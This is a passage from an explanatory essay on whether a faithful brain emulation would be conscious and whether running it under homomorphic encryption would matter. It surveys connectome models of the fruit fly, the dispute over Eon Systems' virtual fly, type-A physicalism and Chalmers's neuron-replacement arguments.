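# Whether an emulated brain is conscious, and whether encrypting it makes a difference

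## What a brain emulation is and what is being asked about it

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the internal causal dynamics of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. It is also called whole brain emulation or, when the aim is to transfer a person's mind to a computer, mind uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but philosophers argue about the case because a program that did everything a brain does would have the brain's organisation without its living tissue, and in people the two always occur together. Another version of the case adds homomorphic encryption, a technique that lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. An emulation run this way would still go through all its steps, but its states would look like random numbers to anyone without the secret key.

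### How a brain would become a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a working model from both. Experimenters record activity while the animal is alive, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules that light up when neurons are active. Mapping happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to each other and at how many synapses, or points of contact.

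A connectome by itself computes nothing. Someone has to add rules for how neurons respond to one another, and a model of the fruit fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows how simple the rules can be. Each neuron in it is of the "leaky integrate-and-fire" type: it adds up incoming signals, loses some of the total as time passes, and fires and resets when the total crosses a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains where the numbers come from. Let A_ij be the number of synapses running from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus sign if they excite neuron i and a minus sign if they inhibit it. The strength of the connection is then

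w_ij = c × A_ij

where c is a single constant for the whole brain, which the modellers found by trial and error. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same time constants. An article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?") draws the line between data and assumption at exactly this point. The map supplies the pattern of connections and their number. The plus and minus signs come from a machine-learning system that guesses each synapse's chemical messenger from the microscope images, and the modellers chose the rest.

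Even so, the model gets some things right. When Shiu's group switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread over a few synapses to MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. A live fly extends its proboscis when it touches sugar. The group then tested the model's predictions in living flies by using light to activate the cells identified by the model. Some of the predictions were correct, but others were not.

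Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "simulation" if it matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and an "emulation" if it matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. Their example is a chatbot trained on somebody's diary. It may copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would draw on the memory trace in the copied brain, or report that there was none. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the example of a Commodore 64 emulator, which runs the old computer's software unmodified because it recreates the machine's instruction set and timing.

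Nobody knows what level of detail a faithful emulation needs. It might be enough to model neurons and synapses, or it might be necessary to include hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. Experiments can show which details a model needs to reproduce the original brain's firing and behavior. Whether experience needs the same details is a separate question, and their report does not address consciousness.

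### Where the work stands in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring about ten times. Models of it with simulated bodies reproduce some of its behaviour. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026 *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

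Beyond insects, the maps are unfinished. Several groups have imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish, and a fully proofread map is in progress. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons, few of them proofread. The human sample is similar in volume, and people had fully checked just 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Computers have run networks approaching that size, but the neurons were much simplified and the wiring was not copied from any human brain, so these runs tested the hardware.

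Cost is part of the difficulty. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that human proofreading of one mouse connectome would cost 7 to 21 billion dollars. Better software has since cut that cost sharply. The limits on recording neurons look harder to overcome. As of the 2025 report, no one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell, and the report expects this to stay out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, which seems to me a guess of little use.

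### The dispute over the uploaded fly

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself when simulated dust gathers on it, and eats. Eon called this the first "multi-behavior brain upload". It attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in its launch text, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal" and said that nobody knows what its experience is, but that Eon takes seriously the possibility that it has any.

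Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published three days after the video, is much more modest in its claims. The fly's brain is Shiu's 2024 model. Events in the virtual world switch on particular sensory neurons, the model updates, and every 15 milliseconds the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. Two of the chosen cells steer, another sets forward speed, and so on. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the gait of real flies, then move the legs. Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body by hand. The visual activity in the model barely affected what the fly did, and learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

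Critics focused on the controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, described a "puppet effect", in which the brain model works as a switch that sets off walking routines already present in the body. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and training the link between them by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Brunton on the need for care, and reports the view of Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, that any random network attached in this way might produce a walking fly. A peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, the paper by Brunton's team, called Eon's talk of brain uploading deceptive. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering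 and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded to The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

The Transmitter says Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes using imitation learning and hand-set links. The criticism holds either way, because the walking comes from the trained parts and so isn't evidence about the brain model. The brain model does supply the route from taste and touch neurons to the commands for feeding and grooming, but Shiu's group had already shown that in 2024 with a model that had no body. For a stricter test that looks inside the model, Carboncopies would check whether the digital fly's internal compass behaves like a living fly's, whether it changes state in the same way, and whether it carries the memories of an individual.

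After the male fly map appeared in September, hobbyists had virtual flies playing the video game Beat Saber and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The first claim is well supported. Andregg disputes the second, and no measurement that either side has offered bears on it, because it depends on what consciousness requires. The philosophical arguments therefore assume a much better machine than Eon's, one that would pass every test of internal correspondence for a human brain.

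### The terms of the question

A system is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. A person biting into a lemon experiences its taste, but a lemon squeezer presumably experiences nothing.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is either physical or fixed by the physical facts. A physicalist about toothache holds that the state of the tooth, nerves and brain determines whether there is pain and how bad it is. Philosophers often express this dependence by saying that mental facts supervene on physical facts, which means that no two situations can differ mentally without differing physically. If mental facts do supervene, and two patients are identical atom for atom in physically identical worlds, then one can't be in pain while the other is comfortable. Type-A physicalists add that someone who knows and understands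 all the physical and functional facts has no further facts about experience left to learn.

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. On this view, if a person sees red because their neurons carry out a certain computation, then silicon chips that carry out the same computation see red too.

A physicalist need not be a functionalist. Someone can hold that experience depends entirely on the physical and also that it depends on the chemistry of living cells. An emulation differs physically from the brain it copies in almost every respect, so supervenience alone leaves open whether it is conscious. Computational functionalism implies that it is conscious, provided that the machine carries out the brain's computation and that this computation is the one that gives rise to consciousness.

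There are also three separate questions to ask about an emulation. The first is whether it has any experience at all. The second is what its experience is like, if it has any. The emulation of a person looking at a tomato might see red, or it might experience something with no human counterpart. The third, which people who hope to be uploaded usually care about most, is whether they would survive, that is, whether the emulation would be the same person as the original. This question can have a different answer from the other two, because two computers could run emulations made from one scan, and both emulations might have rich experiences although they could hardly both be the person who was scanned. Survival belongs to the theory of personal identity, and the arguments that follow concern only the first two questions.

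### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in February and March 2025, about digital minds, meaning any computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. It had 67 respondents: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. The median was 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine-learning systems. However, the median probability that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation was only 15%.

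Those in favour mostly argued that the brain seems special because of how it works rather than what it is made of, and they saw no evidence that experience requires biology. Some gave the gradual replacement argument, which imagines artificial parts replacing a person's neurons one by one while keeping their organisation intact. If experience were tied to biology, experience and thought would have to stop going together at some point during the replacement, which seems implausible. Sceptics answered that computational functionalism is probably false, that experience may need a biological substrate, and that a theory nobody has thought of yet may rule out digital minds. A few respondents doubted that the question has a factual answer, or asked whether "possible" meant logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature.

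Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it. Although a share of philosophers and a median probability are different measures, the gap is reason enough not to rely on the 90%.

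One of the sceptics' reasons, their rejection of computational functionalism, is also weaker than it looks. Caviola and Saad define computational functionalism as the claim that some computational state is necessary and sufficient for experience. A person could reject that claim because they think animals, for example, are conscious without computing anything, and still accept that the right computation would be sufficient in a machine, which is all the case for a conscious emulation requires.

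### The plain emulation and the encrypted one

In the unencrypted case, a computer runs a faithful emulation of a human brain and keeps the state of every simulated neuron in memory in readable form. Does the emulation experience anything, and if so, does it experience what the original brain would have experienced given the same inputs?

In the encrypted case, a computer runs the same emulation under homomorphic encryption, so its states cannot be read without the secret key. The key may be next to the machine, in another galaxy, or destroyed. The question is whether the encryption, the key's location, or the key's destruction changes what the emulation experiences, or whether it experiences anything.

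## Type-A physicalism and borderline cases of consciousness

A few respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that there is any fact about whether a digital mind would have experiences. Type-A physicalism is a worked-out position that supports this doubt. If type-A physicalists are right, some of the disagreement about emulations is about words and values. Other physicalists reject this, as do non-physicalists. Two thought experiments, one about zombies and one about a scientist called Mary, show where these positions differ.

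### Zombies, Mary and six kinds of view

A philosophical zombie is a being that matches a conscious person molecule for molecule, and winces and complains exactly as the person does, but has no experiences. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, and the argument is about whether they could have existed. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, states the argument using P for all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for any truth about experience, for example that a certain person is in pain.

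1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible, even if the laws of nature in our universe rule it out.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

The third premise follows from what physicalism means, since physical facts that fix everything would fix the pain too.

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If what she learns is a new fact, then not all facts are physical.

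Both arguments are inferences from a gap in what people can know or conceive to a gap in the world. Chalmers sorts theories of consciousness into six types by how their proponents respond to these arguments.

| View | Could there be a zombie? | What happens when Mary sees red? |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | No, and on reflection nobody can coherently conceive of one | She learns no new fact and gains at most an ability |
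| Type B | No, although people can conceive of one | She learns an old fact in a new way |
| Type C | No, although people can conceive of one until they understand more | She learns something that she could in principle have worked out |
| Type D: experience is not physical and affects matter | Yes | She learns a fact that is not physical |
| Type E: experience is not physical and has no effect on matter | Yes | She learns a fact that is not physical |
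| Type F: experience, or something that gives rise to it, is the inner nature of matter | Yes, if "physical" covers only the structure and behaviour of matter | She learns about an inner nature that physics does not describe |

Chalmers favours the last three and thinks type C collapses into the others. He argues that physics describes structure and change, from which one can deduce only further facts about structure and change. So either experience is a matter of structure and function, as type A holds, or no further physics will let anyone deduce it. That leaves a physicalist with type A or type B.

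Type-B physicalists compare pain with water. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have learned it by thinking about the word "water". Type-B physicalists suggest that pain may likewise be a certain state of the brain. Chalmers answers that Mary could deduce the truth about water from a complete physical description of the world, because she could work out which substance fills the lakes and boils in kettles. He argues that she could not deduce the truth about pain this way, so type-B physicalists have to accept the identity of pain with a brain state as basic, although elsewhere scientists accept only fundamental laws as basic. Brian Tomasik, who researches how to reduce suffering, agrees with Chalmers. In *Is There a Hard Problem of Consciousness?*, on his website Reducing Suffering, he calls type B dualism in disguise. In a 2017 correction, he admitted that some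 type-B physicalists explain the gap in an unmysterious way, by the peculiar concepts people use to think about their own experience. Chalmers and the leading type-A physicalist, Daniel Dennett, both acknowledged that type B is more popular than type A among physicalist philosophers.

An emulation is not a physical duplicate of the brain, so it is not a zombie in this sense, and ruling out zombies does not show that it has experiences. Type-A physicalists have a more direct argument.

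### Explaining the functions

Applied to an emulation, their case goes like this:

1. All that needs explaining about a mind is what it does: how it tells things apart, remembers, controls behaviour and reports on itself. This includes its beliefs and reports that it has experiences.
2. A complete account of an emulation's workings explains everything it does.
3. So a complete account leaves nothing about the emulation's mind unexplained.
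4. A hidden fact about whether the emulation has experiences would be something that the account left unexplained.
5. So there is no hidden fact.

The second premise is safer for an emulation than for a brain, because an engineer can stop an unencrypted program at any step and read its state. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which Chalmers thinks contradicts something obvious. People report their pains, and the pains also hurt. A theory that explained only the reports would seem to leave out what people wanted to understand.

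Dennett's best-known defence compares consciousness with life. Vitalists once believed that no physical account could explain living things. Biologists then explained growth, metabolism and reproduction, and no further question about life remained. Chalmers replies that vitalists always agreed that what needed explaining was functions such as growth and reproduction. They doubted that physics could explain these, and lost their reason for vitalism when it did. Experience, however, looks from the start like something further to explain. He is right, so the comparison cannot establish the first premise, though it still illustrates well what would follow if the premise were true.

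A better argument starts from the belief that experience is something extra. A full account of a brain would explain why its owner holds that belief, whether or not it is true. Tomasik gives the example of a few lines of code that add any two numbers correctly, except that they give 5 for 2 + 2. A mind that ran on this code and could not inspect it might conclude that addition was deeply mysterious. People's conviction that zombies are conceivable could be a quirk of the same kind. He argues that since people would have this conviction either way, it is poor evidence, and we should prefer the simpler theory. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation might remove an outside observer's reason to believe in experience, but thinks each person has another reason from their own case.

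An emulation makes the difficulty with this reply easier to see. A faithful emulation of Chalmers would write the same papers and insist just as sincerely that it knew about experience from its own case. Anyone who thinks the emulation has no experiences must hold that its conviction is false, even though it reached that conviction by steps matching those in the living Chalmers. This weakens the conviction as evidence but does not refute it, because a type-E dualist can accept all of this. Tomasik admits that he cannot defeat the intuition and is only trying to defuse it.

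The first premise also leaves some room for disagreement about what counts as a function. Chalmers notes that the relevant functions may be very fine-grained, involve a lot of neurobiology and include relations to the environment. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom he classes as type A, thought that consciousness depends partly on a creature's causal and historical links to objects around it. Someone with that view could doubt that an emulation fed invented signals sees a tomato, but the doubt would be about how the emulation is connected to the world, which anyone could check.

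### Dennett, Frankish and Tomasik

Type-A physicalists describe consciousness in different ways. Dennett uses the word "consciousness" for the mechanisms that make information available throughout the brain and let it guide speech and action. His raw data are people's reports about their experience. Keith Frankish defends illusionism, the view that experiences seem to have a private, indescribable quality but do not really have it. In the passages Tomasik quotes, Frankish says we need to explain people's disposition to judge that their experiences have this quality. He says that whether he denies that people have "conscious experiences" depends on whether the phrase is meant to include the quality.

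Tomasik says that people do have phenomenal consciousness and can be wrong only about its nature. He compares it with an election, which is real but consists only of people voting, counting votes and so on. Dennett, Frankish and Tomasik agree about what goes on in the brain and that there is nothing further. They disagree about whether "consciousness" is a good name for those processes. Chalmers regards this sort of disagreement as a matter of terminology.

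Dennett and Tomasik differ more in how widely they apply the word "conscious". Dennett ties the capacity to suffer to having wide-ranging and finely discriminating desires and expectations, which few systems have. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, uses "computation" for any lawlike change. All physical processes are computations in that sense, and he attributes some flavour of consciousness to all of them, including those in rocks. He calls this a kind of poetry. He does not believe that rocks contain faint feelings, and he warns against imagining full-fledged minds in simple things.

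### How an emulation could be like a virus

A virus has genes, evolves by natural selection and makes copies of itself, but it has no cells or metabolism and can reproduce only inside a host. Biologists disagree about whether it is alive. Its dependence on a host does not settle the matter, since some bacteria that they count as living also need one. Biologists know what a virus does, and none of them suspects that a better microscope would reveal a hidden spark of life in it. They have to decide whether "alive" is a useful word for it.

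For a type-A physicalist, asking whether a digital mind is really conscious can be like asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. Tomasik makes this comparison in *Dissolving confusion about consciousness*, also on Reducing Suffering. A faithful emulation of a human brain would hardly be a borderline case, because it would do nearly everything that leads people to call each other conscious. One could still reserve the word "conscious" for creatures with biological neurons, much as textbooks reserve "life" for things made of cells, but Tomasik finds both restrictions arbitrary. Partial emulations are harder cases, such as a human brain model without hormones, or one with so many links between brain regions removed that information no longer spreads beyond a few of them.

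On type-A physicalism, it may be indeterminate in a borderline case whether there is any experience at all, because the word "conscious" has no precise boundary and nothing else could supply one. This is a stronger claim than that consciousness comes in degrees. A drowsy person's experience may be faint, but they definitely have some.

Type-A physicalism still leaves much to discover. Tomasik lists operations that probably belong to pain, and an engineer can check an emulation for each of them: classifying a stimulus as bad, recoiling from it, learning to avoid it, attending to its source, storing an unpleasant memory of it, and trying to escape at the expense of other goals. Eon's virtual fly has little or no capacity to learn, so at least the learning and the unpleasant memory are absent. Andregg remarks that nobody knows what the fly's experience is. A type-A physicalist would reply that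 anything still unknown about the fly concerns what the model does, and that Eon can look it up. Tomasik can answer the question about encryption quickly by the same reasoning, because an emulation has no extra property for encryption to hide or remove.

### Does everything count a little?

In October 2016 Tomasik discussed this with Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who was investigating which beings deserve moral concern. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), show that the two agreed on much about consciousness but still disagreed about what has it. Both were physicalists and functionalists. Muehlhauser was not certain that he was a type-A physicalist, but felt much closer to that view than to type B. Both expected consciousness to have no sharp boundary, just as there is no exact point at which a program becomes face-recognition software.

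Muehlhauser thought that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, before it has any consciousness at all, but Tomasik thought that every system has some. Tomasik pictures a concept as a cluster of typical examples in a space with many dimensions, and measures how well a thing fits the concept by how close it is to the centre of the cluster. On this view, nothing is infinitely far from the centre, so everything fits a little. For example, a human might fit "conscious" at 99% and an electron at 0.01%, while a turtle might fit "mammal" at 0.1%.

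Muehlhauser objected that nobody uses concepts this way. He said that an electron isn't furniture to a tiny degree, and that someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs. He called the result "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik conceded the point for ordinary talk but thought that small degrees of fit matter to an agent trying to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible might have to decide whether an astronomical number of electrons was worth more than one table. The universe has about 10^80 electrons. If each had the illustrative moral weight of 0.01%, and a human had a weight of about 1, the electrons together would have about as much moral weight as 10^76 humans. Tomasik didn't estimate the actual weight, but it would have to be less than 10^-80 per electron to keep the total below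 one human.

Muehlhauser has the better of this exchange. Let d be a system's distance from the centre of the cluster. Tomasik needs a rule such as

fit = 1 / (1 + d)

which never reaches zero however large d becomes. A rule that falls steadily and stops at zero beyond some distance r,

fit = max(0, 1 − d / r)

uses the same picture of concepts and has no consequences for electrons. Type-A physicalism does not favour either rule, so Tomasik's panpsychism is an addition to it. The notes record that the two men's practical conclusions might come close together if Tomasik's scale were cut off at some very small value.

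They also disagreed about a giant lookup table, a machine that stores a ready-made answer to every possible input. Muehlhauser would not care morally about such a machine, even if it behaved just like a person and used more computation than a brain, because its internal operations are the wrong kind. Tomasik grants it a shallow kind of consciousness, unlike a human's. This worry does not apply to a brain emulation, because it copies more than the brain's answers.

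### A fact that nobody can find

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, thinks the comparison with viruses is wrong. *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block 2002) distinguishes deflationists, who define experience in terms of thought, representation or function, from phenomenal realists like Block, who hold that experience is something real that no such definition captures. His test case is Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction*, a survey of Block's work, quotes his description of Data as "a merely superficial functional isomorph of us". This means that Data's beliefs, desires and sensations cause one another and his behaviour as ours do, but the machinery underneath is different.

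Every human experience comes with a functional role and a biological state that fills it. Data is conscious if experience belongs to the role, but may not be if it belongs to the biology. Experiments on people cannot separate the two, because people always have both, and people's concepts of their own experiences don't reveal which one matters. Block concludes that we have no rational ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he is not. He calls this the "harder problem". Unlike the "hard problem" of explaining how a brain state could give rise to experience at all, it is about knowledge, and it arises only for someone who has the idea of other minds.

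An emulation is more like a human being than Data is, because it also copies the causal relations among neurons. It still differs in material, so a type-B physicalist faces the same two hypotheses about it. On this view, there is a fact about whether the emulation feels anything, but perhaps no one could discover it. On the type-A view, someone who has read the program has no further fact to discover about whether the emulation is conscious. Any remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "conscious" or what to care about.

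### Whether pain can be a matter of classification

Suppose that an emulated woman is in a simulated dentist's chair and the simulated anaesthetic fails. It seems that either it hurts or it doesn't, and that no decision by philosophers about how to use the word "pain" could make it hurt less. Pain has a subject, who can tell whether it hurts without consulting a definition, whereas classifying an object as a table or a virus as alive makes no difference to how anyone feels.

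A type-A physicalist can first say that this is not a borderline case. If the emulation is faithful, the woman recoils, cannot think of anything else, begs the dentist to stop and dreads the next appointment. "Pain" applies to her as clearly as it does to anybody, and a philosopher who withheld the word would be misusing it. In the election comparison, our choice of words may settle whether a show of hands in a chess club counts as an election, but not whether people in a country cast votes.

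One can support the objection with the philosopher John Searle's principle that, for consciousness, the appearance is the reality. If it seems to the woman that she is in pain, then she is in pain. Tomasik agrees that something real happens when a person seems to be in pain, but he thinks the principle doesn't settle what that is, and that it may consist entirely of the functions he lists.

These replies work well for the faithful emulation but less well for a degraded one. Suppose engineers remove parts of the woman's emulation one at a time, first her ability to remember the appointment, then her ability to plan an escape, then most of her attention, and trigger the toothache after each step. At some stage a type-A physicalist has to say that there is no fact about whether it hurts, beyond the facts about which operations still run. Most people cannot make sense of that when they imagine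 themselves in her place. This difficulty does not refute type A, because type-A physicalists already reject, in their first premise, the intuition that there must be an answer. But it is a real drawback, and anyone who finds indeterminate pain unintelligible has a reason to prefer type B or one of the non-physicalist views, even though those views raise unanswerable questions of their own.

### Deciding how to treat an emulation

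Tomasik proposes that, if consciousness is partly a matter of definition, people should call a process conscious to the degree that they feel moral concern about it, rather than use the definition to decide who gets protection. This rule is awkward for someone who wants to know whether to care about an emulation. Asking whether it is conscious would not help, because the answer would depend on how much they already cared.

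The person can ask why pain matters in the cases they are sure of. Someone who objects to a patient's agony because it fills her attention and wrecks everything she was trying to do has the same objection when an emulation is in that state. To make an exception for silicon, they need a reason that they would accept on reflection. Tomasik and Muehlhauser saw little hope of an experiment that could decide between their moral intuitions. They thought that learning many more facts and noticing how their intuitions changed might provide a little evidence.

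Tomasik does not fully follow his own theory. According to Open Philanthropy, he dislikes the idea that suffering in fundamental physics could outweigh everything else, and would like to limit his concern to something like complex vertebrates. He compromises by using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's method of treating moral theories like parties in a parliament, each with some influence over the decision.

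People who build emulations need a simpler policy. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real ones. If researchers would need a good reason to run a harmful experiment on a mouse, they would also need one to run it on an emulated mouse. This policy suits both a type-B physicalist, who worries about a fact we may never discover, and a type-A physicalist, who is unsure what they would care about after more thought. It may make researchers more cautious than necessary.

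The policy works only as well as the analogy between an emulation and the original animal. An emulation that lacks learning or hormones is an incomplete copy, and somebody has to decide how much the missing parts matter. Doubts about whether flies are conscious would also apply to an emulated fly. In a report updated in 2018, Muehlhauser investigated which beings merit moral concern, using consciousness as his criterion, and reached no strong conclusions about other species. The policy is clearer for a faithful emulation of a human, because nobody doubts that the original could suffer.

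## Arguments that a working emulation would be conscious

For a type-A physicalist, a faithful emulation of a human brain is about as clear a case of consciousness as a living human. Dualists and type-B physicalists need some further reason to think so, because on their views a system's functions may not settle what it feels. The best-known reason comes from imagining surgeons who replace a brain piece by piece. Several philosophers had described such cases before Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used them to argue that experience depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

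### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers calls the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts its functional organisation. To specify it, one lists the parts, the states that each part can be in, and a rule for each part:

s_i(t + 1) = f_i(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), x(t))

Here s_i(t) is the state of part i at time t, and x(t) is the input from outside. Similar rules give the outputs. The list does not specify what the parts are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they are in corresponding states and the same list describes both in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably detailed enough. He claims that functional isomorphs have exactly the same experiences, and calls this the principle of organisational invariance.

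Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a woman's brain with a silicon chip. The chip takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did and sends out the same signals in response. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron, connect the two chips directly, and carry on until no neurons remain. Applied to emulations, the argument runs as follows:

1. For every neuron there could be an artificial part that responds to all inputs exactly as the neuron would.
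2. If surgeons replace neurons with such parts, the brain's functional organisation stays the same at every step, and so does the patient's behaviour.
3. The patient is conscious at the start, so during the series her experience vanishes suddenly, fades or remains.
4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. It does not fade.
6. So it remains, and the all-silicon brain is conscious.
7. If the all-silicon brain is conscious, so is a faithful emulation of the same brain on a computer.
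8. So the emulation is conscious.

Chalmers defends the fourth premise by describing what a sudden loss would involve. Replacing a single neuron with its chip would eliminate a rich visual field entirely, and surgeons could switch the field on and off by swapping the two back and forth. No known law of nature contains a jump like that, and any particular point for it, such as when 50% or 25% of the neurons remain, would be arbitrary.

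For the fifth premise, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. If experience fades, Joe sees pale pink where he used to see bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd, and feels only a twinge of his headache. Yet he raves about the uniforms and complains about the noise and the headache, because he is functionally identical to someone who experiences it all vividly. He is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Falling asleep also dims experience, but a drowsy person reacts more slowly and doesn't believe they are wide awake. Chalmers knows of no case in which a healthy mind is as wrong about its own experience as Joe's.

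### Whether the experience would be the same

This argument leaves open whether the all-silicon woman sees red or blue when she looks at an apple. Her colours could shift gradually during the operations without making her wrong about how vivid they are or how many shades she can distinguish. Chalmers has a second argument against such a shift.

Suppose she would end up seeing blue. If the surgeons proceed in steps of 10%, she must see noticeably different colours at two neighbouring stages, since ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeons build a silicon copy of the tenth of the brain in which those two stages differ, install it beside the original tissue, and fit a switch that puts one or the other in control. Each time they flip the switch, her experience of the apple's colour changes. But her functional organisation is the same in both positions,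 so she never thinks that anything has changed, even if she is staring at the apple. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia" and finds it even less credible than fading qualia.

Chalmers limits the replacement to a small part of the brain because flipping a switch that controlled half of it might each time create a new person who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument also can't rule out differences in experience too slight to notice, or the possibility that consciousness depends on the system's speed or history. Chalmers thinks it would be strange if nature allowed only these exceptions. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger than this one.

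Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, argues that an emulation probably has experience, but with a different "texture" because its physical states are different, much as a digital copy of a 35 mm film keeps the picture in another medium. The emulation would recall its old life in the new texture and so report no change. Chalmers finds this sort of unnoticed change absurd, and he has a good answer to Özkural. The molecules in a living brain also change constantly while its functions stay the same, so if material could alter experience without affecting function, everyone's experience of colour might be changing now without their noticing. Özkural would have to explain why the difference between neurons and silicon matters when these smaller differences do not.

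### What a dualist gets from the argument

The argument is for people who think there is more to experience than functions. They need only accept that, under the laws of nature in our universe, the right organisation always comes with pain. They can still deny that pain is a function. Chalmers calls this view nonreductive functionalism. He can still hold that zombies are possible in a universe with different laws.

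Chalmers's argument also bears on Block's harder problem. In humans, the functional role and the biology that fills it always occur together, but Chalmers imagines them separated and argues that tying experience to the biology has implausible consequences. This gives a type-B physicalist a reason to identify pain with the brain's organisation rather than its chemistry.

### Searle's trapped patient

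John Searle accepts that experience might fade but doubts that the patient would fail to notice. In a passage Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while her behaviour continues outside her control. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees, she wants to shout that she is going blind, but hears her own voice calmly say that she sees a red object.

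Chalmers replies that there is no part of her brain in which the horror could occur. Her remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have if she were enjoying the game, and Searle does not think that the chips produce the horror. Her new thoughts would have to be independent of everything happening in her brain, which only an extreme dualist could accept. This argument rules out Searle's version, but not one in which she goes blind and contentedly believes that she can see.

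Patients with Anton syndrome are wrong about their own experience in this way. They are blind after brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that Joe's introspection is failing badly, and that calling him healthy merely because he functions like a healthy person begs the question. Euan McLean's *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* adds a related objection from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: Chalmers is trying to persuade people who don't trust the all-silicon woman when she says that she is conscious, and they have no obvious reason to trust her when she is half silicon either.

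Both objections are fair, because the evidence that people can usually trust their judgments about their own experience comes from humans with ordinary brains. But anyone who accepts fading also has to accept that, even in an ordinary brain, the experience of red doesn't cause the belief "I see red". If the surgeons can remove the experience without disturbing the belief, then whatever produced the experience was never needed to produce the belief. Type-E dualists already accept this odd conclusion, but most other people would be reluctant to accept it just to maintain that silicon isn't conscious.

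It wouldn't help to perform the operation. Chalmers imagines having the switch fitted in his own head, and predicts that he would report a constant red and become more convinced than ever. But a functional isomorph makes the same report whatever happens to its experience:

P(report | experience stays) = P(report | experience changes) = 1

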